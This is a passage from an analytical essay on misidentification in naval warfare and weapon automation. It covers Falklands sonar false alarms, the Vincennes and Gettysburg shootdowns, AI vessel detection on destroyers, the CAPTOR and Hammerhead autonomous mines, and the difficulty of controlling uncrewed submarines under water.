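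If each attack used two weapons, 150 to 200 weapons would mean 75 to 100 attacks. Even if five of those were aimed at the San Luis, only 5% to 7% of the attacks would have had a real target. The figures are illustrative, but they show the rare-target problem in a war.

The false targets were probably whales, shoals of fish, wrecks and features of the seabed. Accounts by British sailors mention whales killed by their weapons. A whale is large enough to return a strong echo and can swim at the speed of a slow submarine. A wreck can be mistaken for a submarine lying still on the bottom to hide. In the shallow water around the Falklands, echoes from the seabed could also mask a submarine's echo.

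A missed submarine could have decided the war, because the task force depended on two aircraft carriers and losing either might have ended the campaign. Both navies knew what a submarine could do after the British submarine HMS Conqueror torpedoed the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano on 2 May, killing 323 people. Dropping an unnecessary depth charge did little harm by comparison, though each false alarm used up helicopter hours, crews' attention and a limited stock of weapons.

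### What the San Luis was doing

The San Luis left port on 11 April under Commander Fernando Azcueta. About a week later, its fire-control computer failed, and the crew could not repair it. They had to work out each target's course, speed and range by hand, and could guide only one torpedo at a time.

On 1 May, Azcueta fired a wire-guided torpedo from roughly 9 km at what he believed was a British warship. The guidance wire broke within minutes and the torpedo missed. The frigates HMS Brilliant and HMS Yarmouth, helped by helicopters, spent much of that day and night hunting a submarine. According to Azcueta, his submarine released decoys and lay on the seabed while weapons exploded, some of them nearby.

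A week later, the Argentine crew seems to have made the same mistake as the British. They detected what they thought was a submarine and fired a torpedo at it. They heard an explosion, but no British submarine was hit. The target may have been a whale, and the torpedo may have struck the seabed.

On the night of 10 May, the San Luis attacked the frigates HMS Arrow and HMS Alacrity near the northern entrance to Falkland Sound. One torpedo failed to leave its tube. The crew fired another from about 5 km, but its guidance wire broke. Arrow's crew later found damage to the decoy the ship towed to lure torpedoes away, which the torpedo may have caused. The frigates' crews do not appear to have noticed the attack at the time.

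Explanations for the torpedo failures include faulty wiring during maintenance, errors in the manual calculations, and firing from too far away or too deep. Even though the British attacked many objects that posed no threat, they failed to find a submarine that came within torpedo range of their ships.

The San Luis returned to port around 19 May, and no Argentine submarine replaced her. Any submarine contact the British attacked near the islands after that was false. British crews could not know this, so they had to keep treating each contact as a possible threat until the Argentine surrender on 14 June.

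### Whether a trained classifier would have helped

Nobody appears to have tested a modern classifier on sonar recordings from either campaign, so its effect can only be inferred. That effect would probably have depended less on the type of network than on its training data and how the crew responded to its warnings.

Mistaking a ship's own noise for a torpedo is the error that a classifier could most plausibly have prevented. A navy can record a ship making hard turns at 30 knots with no torpedo nearby, label the recordings correctly and repeat the test in different seas. The software could also use the ship's speed and rudder angle. Even a simple check on direction might help. When a ship turns 60 degrees, the bearing of a distant source relative to the ship changes by about 60 degrees, while that of noise from the ship's own stern stays roughly the same.

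A classifier trained only on exercises at 15 to 20 knots would have had the same gap in its training as Maddox's sonar team. This distribution shift could have led it to classify the ship's own propeller noise as a torpedo, perhaps with high confidence.

A program could also have multiplied the error. It can issue a new warning every few seconds, and if it were connected to automatic evasion, the ship could turn again without anyone passing on the report. Sending the warnings to both destroyers would have made both turn, adding more noise. Blocking torpedo warnings during turns would break this cycle, but would leave the crew without warnings while they were trying to avoid a real torpedo.

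The effect of a crew's expectations is harder to remove. The warning from the listening post would not have changed a network's weights or scores, but a frightened operator could still have lowered the threshold or believed a weak score. Taking a warning into account is reasonable in principle. Suppose a sound is ten times as likely when a torpedo is present as when there is none. Hearing it should raise a crew's estimate of the chance of a torpedo to about 1% if they started at one in 1,000, and to about 91% if they started at 50%.

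The calculation is correct in both cases, but the second result depends on the accuracy of the 50% estimate. Software that combined sonar with radar and intelligence reports could therefore have made the same mistake as Maddox's crew, particularly if it counted the radar contact twice, first to classify the noise and then to confirm the attack. Showing the sonar score separately would at least let an officer see how much of the conclusion came from the sound. The same issue arises in air defence, where crews interpret uncertain tracks while expecting an attack.

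In the Falklands, a classifier might have prevented some attacks on whales if its training data had included many whale echoes recorded in similar water with the same type of sonar. Recordings of whale calls would have helped less, because a silent whale still returns an echo. A chart of wrecks would probably have prevented more of the false alarms they caused than a neural network would have, although a submarine could hide beside a wreck. Both the software and the crew might have failed to recognize a submarine on the seabed.

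A commander protecting an aircraft carrier would probably have set the classifier's threshold low and accepted many false contacts, as in a mine search. The classifier could still have ranked the contacts so that helicopters investigated the most likely submarines first, but if it had ranked the San Luis low, a helicopter might have reached her too late.

### Combat records as training data

The most lasting problem is the lack of reliable labels. If engineers had built a training set from Ogier's report in 1964, it would have included 23 or more examples of false alarms, which might have been useful. But the three most convincing sounds would have been labelled as torpedoes, when they were almost certainly something else.

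Anti-submarine attacks produce similar errors. When a contact disappears after a depth charge explodes, the crew may have sunk a submarine, driven it away, killed a whale or lost the echo in the bubbles. If the contact was a whale, recording the attack as a success would train the classifier to report whales as submarines. Contacts that leave no wreckage are also hard to label, because the San Luis was a real submarine and left none.

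Comparing the two sides' logs after a war can correct some labels. If a British ship recorded a contact far from the San Luis's position, engineers could label it as false. A contact near the submarine would remain uncertain, because the positions both crews recorded might be wrong by several kilometres, and the British may have been attacking a nearby wreck. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the decisive evidence was North Vietnamese radio traffic, which few of the people judging the sonar reports could have seen.

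Excluding uncertain contacts from the dataset, as the Polish team did with unclear mine images, would remove many of the hardest cases. A navy could instead store each recording with the estimated probability that the contact was a submarine and the reasons for that estimate, then revise it if new evidence appeared. Engineers would still need confirmed recordings from exercises to test the classifier, and those would come mostly from friendly submarines that were not carrying out real attacks.

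## Two mistaken shootings by US cruisers, in 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and fired at a second. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. Both ships had Aegis, an air defence system that automates much of the work between detecting an aircraft and launching a missile. On both ships, the captain decided to fire. The errors involved radar, but a submarine captain using sonar likewise depends on processed data and on other people's reports of it.

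### What Aegis does and what it leaves to people

The Aegis radar, SPY-1, steers its beams electronically, so it can search the sky and follow many aircraft at once. The software gives each contact a track number, calculates its course, speed and altitude, and sends the track to other ships over a data link.

The main aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship transmits a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. A newer encrypted mode, Mode 5, can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is an enemy.

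People have to work out what kind of aircraft a radar track represents. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

Once the crew has declared a track hostile, the software calculates when a missile could reach it and schedules the radar beam that guides the missile in its last seconds of flight. What the software can do without permission depends on which mode it is in, and public descriptions of Aegis usually list four modes.

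| Mode | What the software does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and calculates whether a missile can reach it | Start each step of the engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Carries out some steps for tracks that match stored rules | Complete the other steps and order the shot |
| Automatic | Prepares the whole engagement | Approve the launch |
| Automatic-special | Fires at any track that matches the rules | Step in to stop it |

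The crew sets the rules in advance. A rule might cover any track that is low, fast, heading for the ship and not replying to IFF. Only the last mode lets the ship fire without human approval.

The Vincennes had two close-in guns as a last defence against missiles. On the day of the shooting, one was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, and the other was out of order. Several people had to approve the launch of the missiles that hit the airliner.

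### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His team had magnetic tapes that recorded the ship's radar data and many of the operators' button presses, and could compare them with what the crew remembered. The tapes did not record what the captain, Will Rogers, and his closest advisers had selected on their own consoles.

After Iranian boats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US commanders had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Like the crew of the Maddox in 1964, Rogers's crew had reason to expect an enemy.

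| GMT | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
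| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the fleet commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits the airliner |

### How the airliner became an F-14

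The identification supervisor used a separate device to query aircraft. It accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and this setting did not follow the track on the screen. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, but the device still accepted replies only from the airport's distance. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied with Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The weather that day could carry radio signals unusually far over the water.

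The supervisor thought the reply came from the airliner. The main Aegis computers held only one code for that track, the civil one that Bandar Abbas had assigned. Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. The label did not show that it was based on a code that had appeared only once, briefly.

At 06:51, one officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers and his air defence adviser that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed on the screen.

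### The climb that the crew reported as a descent

The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit it. In the last minute, however, a petty officer who relayed information about tracks reported that it was descending and speeding up. By the end he was shouting. Three others supported his report, though they may have been repeating what they had heard.

Rogers's air defence adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown the altitude rising. He passed on the report without checking it, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew were reliable. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and left his staff to read the altitudes. The large screens could not show altitude in real time.

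Fogarty could not establish the cause of the error. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the petty officer, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already believed was happening. He may also have read out the aircraft's distance, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. The crew's memories probably added to the confusion later. Several of them recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was that of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the hit.

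Rogers believed that the crew had confused two aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, then changed the number to 4131. By 06:52, the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away. An operator who entered the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and agreed with Rogers. She considered the failure to tell the two aircraft apart more important than stress.

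Some evidence in the record supports this. One operator selected the new track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The crew later reported 445 knots for the supposed F-14, although the airliner was flying at about 380. But the other aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, and its track left the ship's system within 40 seconds, apparently just before the main reports of a descent began. Fogarty found that the data link never gave both aircraft the same number at once, so a software error is unlikely, but an operator could still have used an old number.

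### Three minutes and 40 seconds

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the boats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment onto the floor. The first report that the aircraft was losing altitude came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

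He had waited longer than he had planned. The airliner took about a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles away to 10, but he got no better information in the extra time. Iranian aircraft also carried missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so a real attacker could already have fired.

Most of the evidence against the aircraft was weaker than it looked. The airliner answered none of the nine radio warnings, but five were on a military frequency that airliners do not normally use. The other four were on the civil distress frequency, which the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The airliner was heading toward the Vincennes, but the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airliner's airway, so any flight on that route would have done the same.

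Experience may have misled the crew too. US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily have come to expect any aircraft suspicious enough to challenge to be military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two sailors correctly identified the track as a regular pilgrim flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not recall it. The captain of the Sides saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and decided that the aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was going to pass his ship at a distance and he was not fighting boats. The sailors' identification does not seem to have reached Rogers.

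The firing procedure still required several people to act. An officer assigned a missile to the track, the missile supervisor asked him to confirm the order aloud and pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned a key. These steps ensured that nobody launched a missile by accident, but they did not require anyone to check the altitude.

### What the inquiry concluded

Fogarty called the performance of Aegis excellent and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. That judgement is fair for the radar but generous for the displays, because the screens the captain watched did not show altitude, the most useful number. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show it there and a way to make the IFF device follow the selected track. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also asked for a display that would separate crucial information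 from the rest.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and Rogers had little time. Fogarty described altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist still sent the air defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

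The false account had spread by then. More than nine hours after the shooting, the Vincennes was still reporting that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Crowe told the public that it had been diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, these claims might have been as hard to disprove as the torpedo reports from the Gulf of Tonkin.

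### The night the Gettysburg fired on its own side

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen on 21 December 2024. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. At about 23:25 GMT, early on 22 December local time, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Its crew had classified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile.

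The first missile hit the jet moments after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Task & Purpose reported that the cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many names and conclusions blacked out. According to passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's means of recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks.

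| System | What it should provide | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Proof that an aircraft is friendly | Old replies stayed on screen, some encrypted replies did not appear, and others did not match up with tracks |
| Link 16 data link | Friendly aircraft's own positions | Frequent failures, including about three hours that evening |
| SPY-1 radar | The ship's own tracks | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, while a helicopter landed |
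| E-2D radar aircraft | A view from above | Radar problems |

The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working, because reports of the faults had not reached them. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they labelled the two jets "unknown" and acted on what investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

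Suppose that 90 of every 100 aircraft and missiles approaching a carrier are friendly, and that enemies never send a friendly reply. If IFF misses only 1% of friendly aircraft, a track that doesn't reply has about an 8% chance of being friendly. If IFF misses half, the chance is about 82%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident that the track is hostile.

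The ship's recent schedule made this worse. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's attack.

### Who objected, and who answered for it

That evening, Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, had been surprised that jets from the attack had switched to air defence, and had called his superiors to question that part of the plan. Public accounts do not mention anyone aboard who opposed the decision to fire. In its summary of the findings, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which suggests that nobody challenged Hodges strongly enough.

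The warnings came from outside the Gettysburg's crew, too late to save the first jet. At 23:25, a legal officer on the carrier group's staff noticed that a supposed missile had the symbol for a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the staff's watch officer gave no order to cease fire, although both missiles had left within about a minute. The crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

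Hodges decided to fire. The investigators found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that the information available to him did not justify the shots. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also blamed people up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology.

The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. Officials said the Navy had taken action against everyone directly involved but refused to give details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and inexperienced crews.

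The published summary blames training, teamwork and the failure to challenge the captain, but does not mention IFF or Link 16. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting faults in Aegis. Poor training helps to explain why the crew did not notice that the system had failed, but training alone would not have fixed the fault.

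### Whether human approval worked

In 1988, the ship's computer had the correct altitude, but crew members misreported it. The supervisor also matched a real Mode II signal to the wrong aircraft. In 2024, the evidence that the jets were friendly was missing or unreliable, and the crew treated its absence as evidence of an enemy. Rogers's team relied too little on accurate equipment and Hodges's team relied too much on faulty equipment, so general advice to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped one crew and harmed the other.

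Human approval prevented neither shooting. Both captains relied on the same mistaken picture as their advisers, so their approval was not an independent check that could catch the error. On the Gettysburg, approval of the second shot came so soon after the first that there was almost no time to learn what the first missile had hit. Human judgement may have saved the third aircraft, but the public accounts don't explain why the crew held fire.

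Automatic engagement would not necessarily have been worse. A rule written for low-flying missiles would have excluded the airliner in 1988, which was at 13,000 feet. Under the same rule, the ship might well have fired on the jets in 2024, because aircraft coming in to land on a carrier are low and approaching, and the ship was not reliably receiving the replies that would have exempted them.

Better checks would have taken little time. The adviser on the Vincennes could have glanced at his readout before passing on the altitude. On the Gettysburg, a prominent warning that IFF was unreliable would have alerted the crew that a missing reply meant little. Software could also have compared the tracks with the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air, if someone had kept the list up to date.

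### Why navies still want automatic defences

A captain who hesitates can also lose people. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not shoot back, the ship's automatic gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark as one influence on Rogers's decision.

Some attacks leave even less time than Rogers had. A radar 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 25 km. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives 84 seconds later. If four arrive together, a captain who considers them one after another has 21 seconds for each, before allowing for the time the ship's own missiles need to reach them.

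The Red Sea campaign offers some evidence that automated defences work. By the time of the Gettysburg shooting, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times. More than 30 American surface warships eventually took part in the fighting, and no US warship is publicly known to have been hit. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile away with a close-in gun built to find and fire at missiles by itself.

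This record supports automatic tracking and rapid engagement, but it provides much less evidence about firing without approval. The Navy has not published how many of its interceptions used automatic-special mode, and many Houthi weapons were slow drones that left more time for a decision. Officials also insisted the carrier group's accidents were preventable despite the constant threat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

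A crew could limit automatic firing to tracks that only a missile is likely to produce, such as one flying low over the sea at 300 metres a second, and require approval for anything slower. That would protect most returning jets, but an enemy could exploit the rule by using slower missiles.

### Vessel detection on five destroyers

The US Navy is now adding machine learning to destroyers that also carry Aegis, initially to detect other ships. In October 2026, Applied Intuition announced a contract to fit its Intelligent Perception System to five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* gives a reported value of $25 million and says the Navy has not named the ships.

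The system analyses images from cameras and infrared sensors. It detects, tracks and classifies vessels and predicts their movement, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). It overlays this information on the images and sounds an alert if a vessel seems to be on a dangerous course. Sailors see the results on the bridge and in the combat information centre.

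The software therefore determines what to mark, how to label it and when to raise an alert, while sailors decide whether to believe the alert, change course or treat a vessel as hostile. In the terms used for sonar, the software's role is advisory. No public description connects the system to weapons. It classifies vessels, not aircraft, so it would not have corrected either cruiser's error.

It is better suited to preventing collisions. In February 2025, less than two months after the Gettysburg shooting, the Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said because its bridge team failed to steer safely past. An alert might have helped if the team had noticed it and acted in time.

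The advice could still influence a decision to fire. If the software labels a fishing boat as a fast attack craft, the label will appear in the room where officers assess threats, and they may give it too much weight, as Rogers's team did with "F-14". Showing the camera picture beside the label would let them check it, but the picture might be too poor for that in fog or at long range, when they most need help.

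The company can also send new versions to ships at sea, so crews could be left not knowing how an update has changed the software's errors, as with SensorMAX. Its plans go beyond navigation. In a March 2026 release on the prototype, Applied Intuition (2026) complained that the Navy's partly autonomous systems still relied on manual work to identify targets and prepare attacks. The computers and cameras on the five destroyers could later run other detection models. Neither the company nor the Navy has published a hit rate or a false alarm rate for the current model.

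## Mines and uncrewed submarines that can attack without an operator

The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR mine entered service in 1979, long before anyone trained neural networks on ship noise. Once a crew had laid it and its arming delay had run out, it could detect a submarine, classify it and launch a torpedo with nobody involved. This is the highest of the four degrees of automation. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, by contrast, had to approve a launch, although their information was poor.

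### How CAPTOR chose a target

CAPTOR is short for "encapsulated torpedo". Aircraft, ships and submarines could lay the mine. According to Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons, the container let out its anchor as it sank, then floated upright at a preset depth. It held a Mark 46 homing torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures (the characteristic noises of different vessels).

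Public accounts describe the attack in outline:

1. Passive sonar in the container detected a vessel. NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, says that it used the "reliable acoustic path", the nearly direct route that sound takes between a vessel near the surface and a deep receiver. The surface layer and its shadow zone matter much less on this route.
2. The analyser classified the vessel. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, published by veterans of a US patrol squadron, says that the system was designed to ignore surface craft and the signatures of friendly submarines.
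3. If the vessel seemed to be a hostile submarine, the torpedo left the container and searched for submerged targets only.
4. The torpedo homed on the submarine and exploded on contact. It could run for 8,000 yards (7.3 km) at 28 knots or more, which takes at most eight and a half minutes.

These accounts do not explain how the analyser weighed the evidence, how many signatures it stored or how close a match had to be.

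The restriction to submerged targets was a second safeguard for surface ships. Suppose a mine detects 20 surface ships a day for 60 days and misclassifies 0.1% of them as submarines. The chance that it launches at a surface ship at least once is about 70%. If the torpedo then independently rejects 99% of surface ships as targets, the chance of an attack on one falls to about 1.2%. The restriction does not protect neutral submarines, because they are also submerged.

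### Years of service and missing test results

Each CAPTOR mine cost about $350,000 in 1985 prices, according to an article in the Naval Submarine League's archive, which says that the cost and the narrow mission limited it to a few regions of the world. Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare* dates CAPTOR's withdrawal to 2001. The National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001) describes a more gradual withdrawal, with most of the stock leaving service and a small number staying for an unspecified time.

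No hit rate or false alarm rate for CAPTOR appears to be public, and there is no evidence from combat either. The National Research Council noted that the United States had attempted no significant mining since it closed Haiphong and other North Vietnamese harbours in 1972, seven years before CAPTOR entered service.

A mine that releases a torpedo can perform poorly even if every part is fairly reliable. If detection, classification, release and the torpedo's search each worked 90% of the time, and their failures were independent, the mine would hit only 66% of the submarines that came within range. Release could be the least reliable step after the mine has spent months in sea water. Even on a submarine with a crew to maintain its weapons, the San Luis, a torpedo failed to leave its tube during the Falklands War.

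The signature library also became outdated. Engineers designed CAPTOR in the 1970s against the fast, deep-running submarines of the time, and by 2001 the Council called it obsolescent. A quiet diesel-electric submarine moving slowly through shallow water would have differed from the targets CAPTOR was designed for. This is the problem known in machine learning as distribution shift, although CAPTOR did not use a trained network.

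### Hammerhead

The US Navy began work on a successor, Hammerhead, in 2018. Scott's *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes it as a moored capsule that, like its predecessor, holds a torpedo, here a Mark 54 modified for underwater launch. The Navy has moved from prototypes to orders in quantity.

| Date of award | Value | What the Navy ordered | Due |
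|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $92.9 million | Design, testing and prototypes | September 2023, or 2026 with all options |
| August 2024 | $20.7 million | More systems | June 2026 |
| March 2026 | $21.5 million | Further system assets | January 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | $229.7 million | 188 more units and eight sets of support equipment | October 2028 |

The source for the first award is Army Recognition's *General Dynamics to deliver anti-submarine mine system Hammerhead prototype to US Navy* (2021), for the second the maker, General Dynamics Mission Systems (2024), and for the third Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026). The latest order, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*, averages about $1.2 million per mine, including support equipment. The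 Navy placed the order without competition, partly because it lacks the complete technical data another company would need to bid.

An order of this size suggests that the Navy is satisfied with the design, but it has published no test results that would let outsiders judge it. The Navy also does not seem to have said whether sailors have received any working mines. An undated U.S. Navy page on mines in service lists neither CAPTOR nor Hammerhead.

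The US Navy's Hammerhead mine will "detect, classify and engage" submarines, according to Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026). Public descriptions don't specify whether the classifier is a trained network, and they are vague about how the mine is controlled. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 reports in *水下也要不對稱 美海軍將加速「錘頭鯊」反潛水雷生產* that a submarine can connect to a mine after it has been laid and operate it remotely. The Navy does not appear to have confirmed this, and a remote link could allow anything from switching the mine off to approving every launch.

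### Why control is harder under water

Operators fly armed drones from another continent by satellite. A mine or submarine can't use the same link, because salt water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. For frequencies up to many millions of hertz, a radio wave loses 8.7 dB for every

δ ≈ 250 ÷ √f metres

of sea water, where f is its frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, which navies use to broadcast to submarines, δ is about 1.8 metres. Ten metres of water then cost 49 dB and leave about one part in 80,000 of the power. At 76 hertz, δ is nearly 29 metres and a signal can reach a submarine more than 100 metres down, but so low a frequency carries very little information. The American system that used it, which closed in 2004, needed about 15 minutes to send three letters.

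The next table gives rough figures for the main links.

| Link | Data rate (bits a second) | Where it works | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite radio | Thousands to millions | Only with an antenna above the surface | Usually under a second |
| Very low frequency radio | Up to a few hundred, from shore or aircraft only | The top 10 to 20 metres of the sea | Slight, but the vessel must be listening |
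| Extremely low frequency radio | Well under one, from shore only | More than 100 metres down | Minutes per code group |
| Sound | Tens to a few thousand | A few kilometres to a few tens | 0.67 seconds per kilometre |
| Blue-green light | Millions | Tens of metres in clear water | Negligible |

The two low-frequency links carry orders in one direction only, because the transmitting antennas are far too large to fit on a mine or small submarine. The links are also less dependable than they appear. GAO's *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems* (1979), an audit for the US Congress, describes problems with the relay aircraft that were the Navy's most survivable wartime link to its missile submarines. Mines would have a much lower priority than those submarines.

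Two-way links underwater usually use sound. Sea water absorbs about 1 dB per kilometre at 10,000 hertz and roughly 15 dB at 50,000, so a long-range link has to use low frequencies and send data slowly. Echoes from the surface and seabed also arrive late and blur the message.

Delay is a smaller obstacle to human approval than these figures suggest. If a mine sends a request to a friendly ship 20 km away, the sound takes 13 seconds to arrive and the reply takes another 13. A submarine passing at 10 knots covers less than 150 metres in that time. Giving the officer enough evidence to judge is harder. A five-second sound recording with 20,000 two-byte measurements a second contains 1.6 million bits. Sending it at 1,000 bits a second would take 27 minutes, during which the submarine would travel about 8 km, further than CAPTOR's torpedo could run. A compressed picture of the sound's frequencies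 might need only 20,000 bits, which would take 20 seconds to send. An officer could make a decision from that picture, though with much less evidence than a sonar operator has.

A mine that asks an operator for permission to attack also reveals its position. If its acoustic modem transmits at 180 dB and a quiet submarine emits 110 dB, the 70 dB difference makes the modem's signal ten million times as powerful, and the submarine would probably hear it and turn away. The mine can receive an order without revealing itself, but it can't confirm that the order arrived unless it transmits. The operator's ship also has to stay within range and make noise, which removes much of the advantage of leaving a mine to work alone.

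### Uncrewed submarines that may carry weapons

Unlike a mine, an uncrewed submarine can come up and raise an antenna to receive orders by satellite, though an enemy may detect the antenna or its signal. Several navies are building uncrewed submarines large enough to carry weapons over long distances.

| Vessel | Owner | Public status | Stated role with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | United States | Boeing delivered a test vehicle in December 2023, about three years late | Laying mines |
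| Ghost Shark | Australia | The government announced an A$1.7 billion fleet in September 2025 | Surveillance and strike |
| Excalibur | United Kingdom | The navy named the 12-metre test vessel in May 2025 | None announced |
| AJX002 | China | China displayed it at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 | Not explained; foreign analysts suspect minelaying |

Carrying a mine and deciding to attack are separate functions. Orca could lay Hammerheads at positions chosen by an officer and be hundreds of kilometres away when one launched. The US Navy wants uncrewed vehicles to lay these mines, according to Defense Daily's *General Dynamics Wins Hammerhead Prototype Mine Contract*. It is also developing MEDUSA, a smaller, expendable minelaying vehicle. Army Recognition's *General Dynamics Tests MEDUSA Unmanned Submarine for Rapid Mine Delivery* (2026) reports early trials off Massachusetts, in which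 the contractor rather than the Navy operated the vehicle.

Manufacturers are also making the distinction between vehicle and torpedo less clear. Anduril, which builds Ghost Shark, has designed a family of small underwater vehicles called Copperhead. The standard version carries sensors, and the Copperhead-M is a torpedo, according to Albon (2025), in *Anduril unveils ‘Copperhead’ line of autonomous underwater vehicles*. A large uncrewed submarine armed with such torpedoes would search for, classify and attack targets, as CAPTOR did, and could also move.

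The countries that own these weapons have policies that allow more autonomy than phrases such as "human control" suggest. US policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. British policy, published in 2022, rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that this may consist of setting the system's limits beforehand. Australia does not appear to have explained how anyone would approve a strike by Ghost Shark. China told United Nations talks in 2022 that it wanted to ban a narrow class of autonomous weapons, limited to those that nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would not cover a mine with a working off switch.

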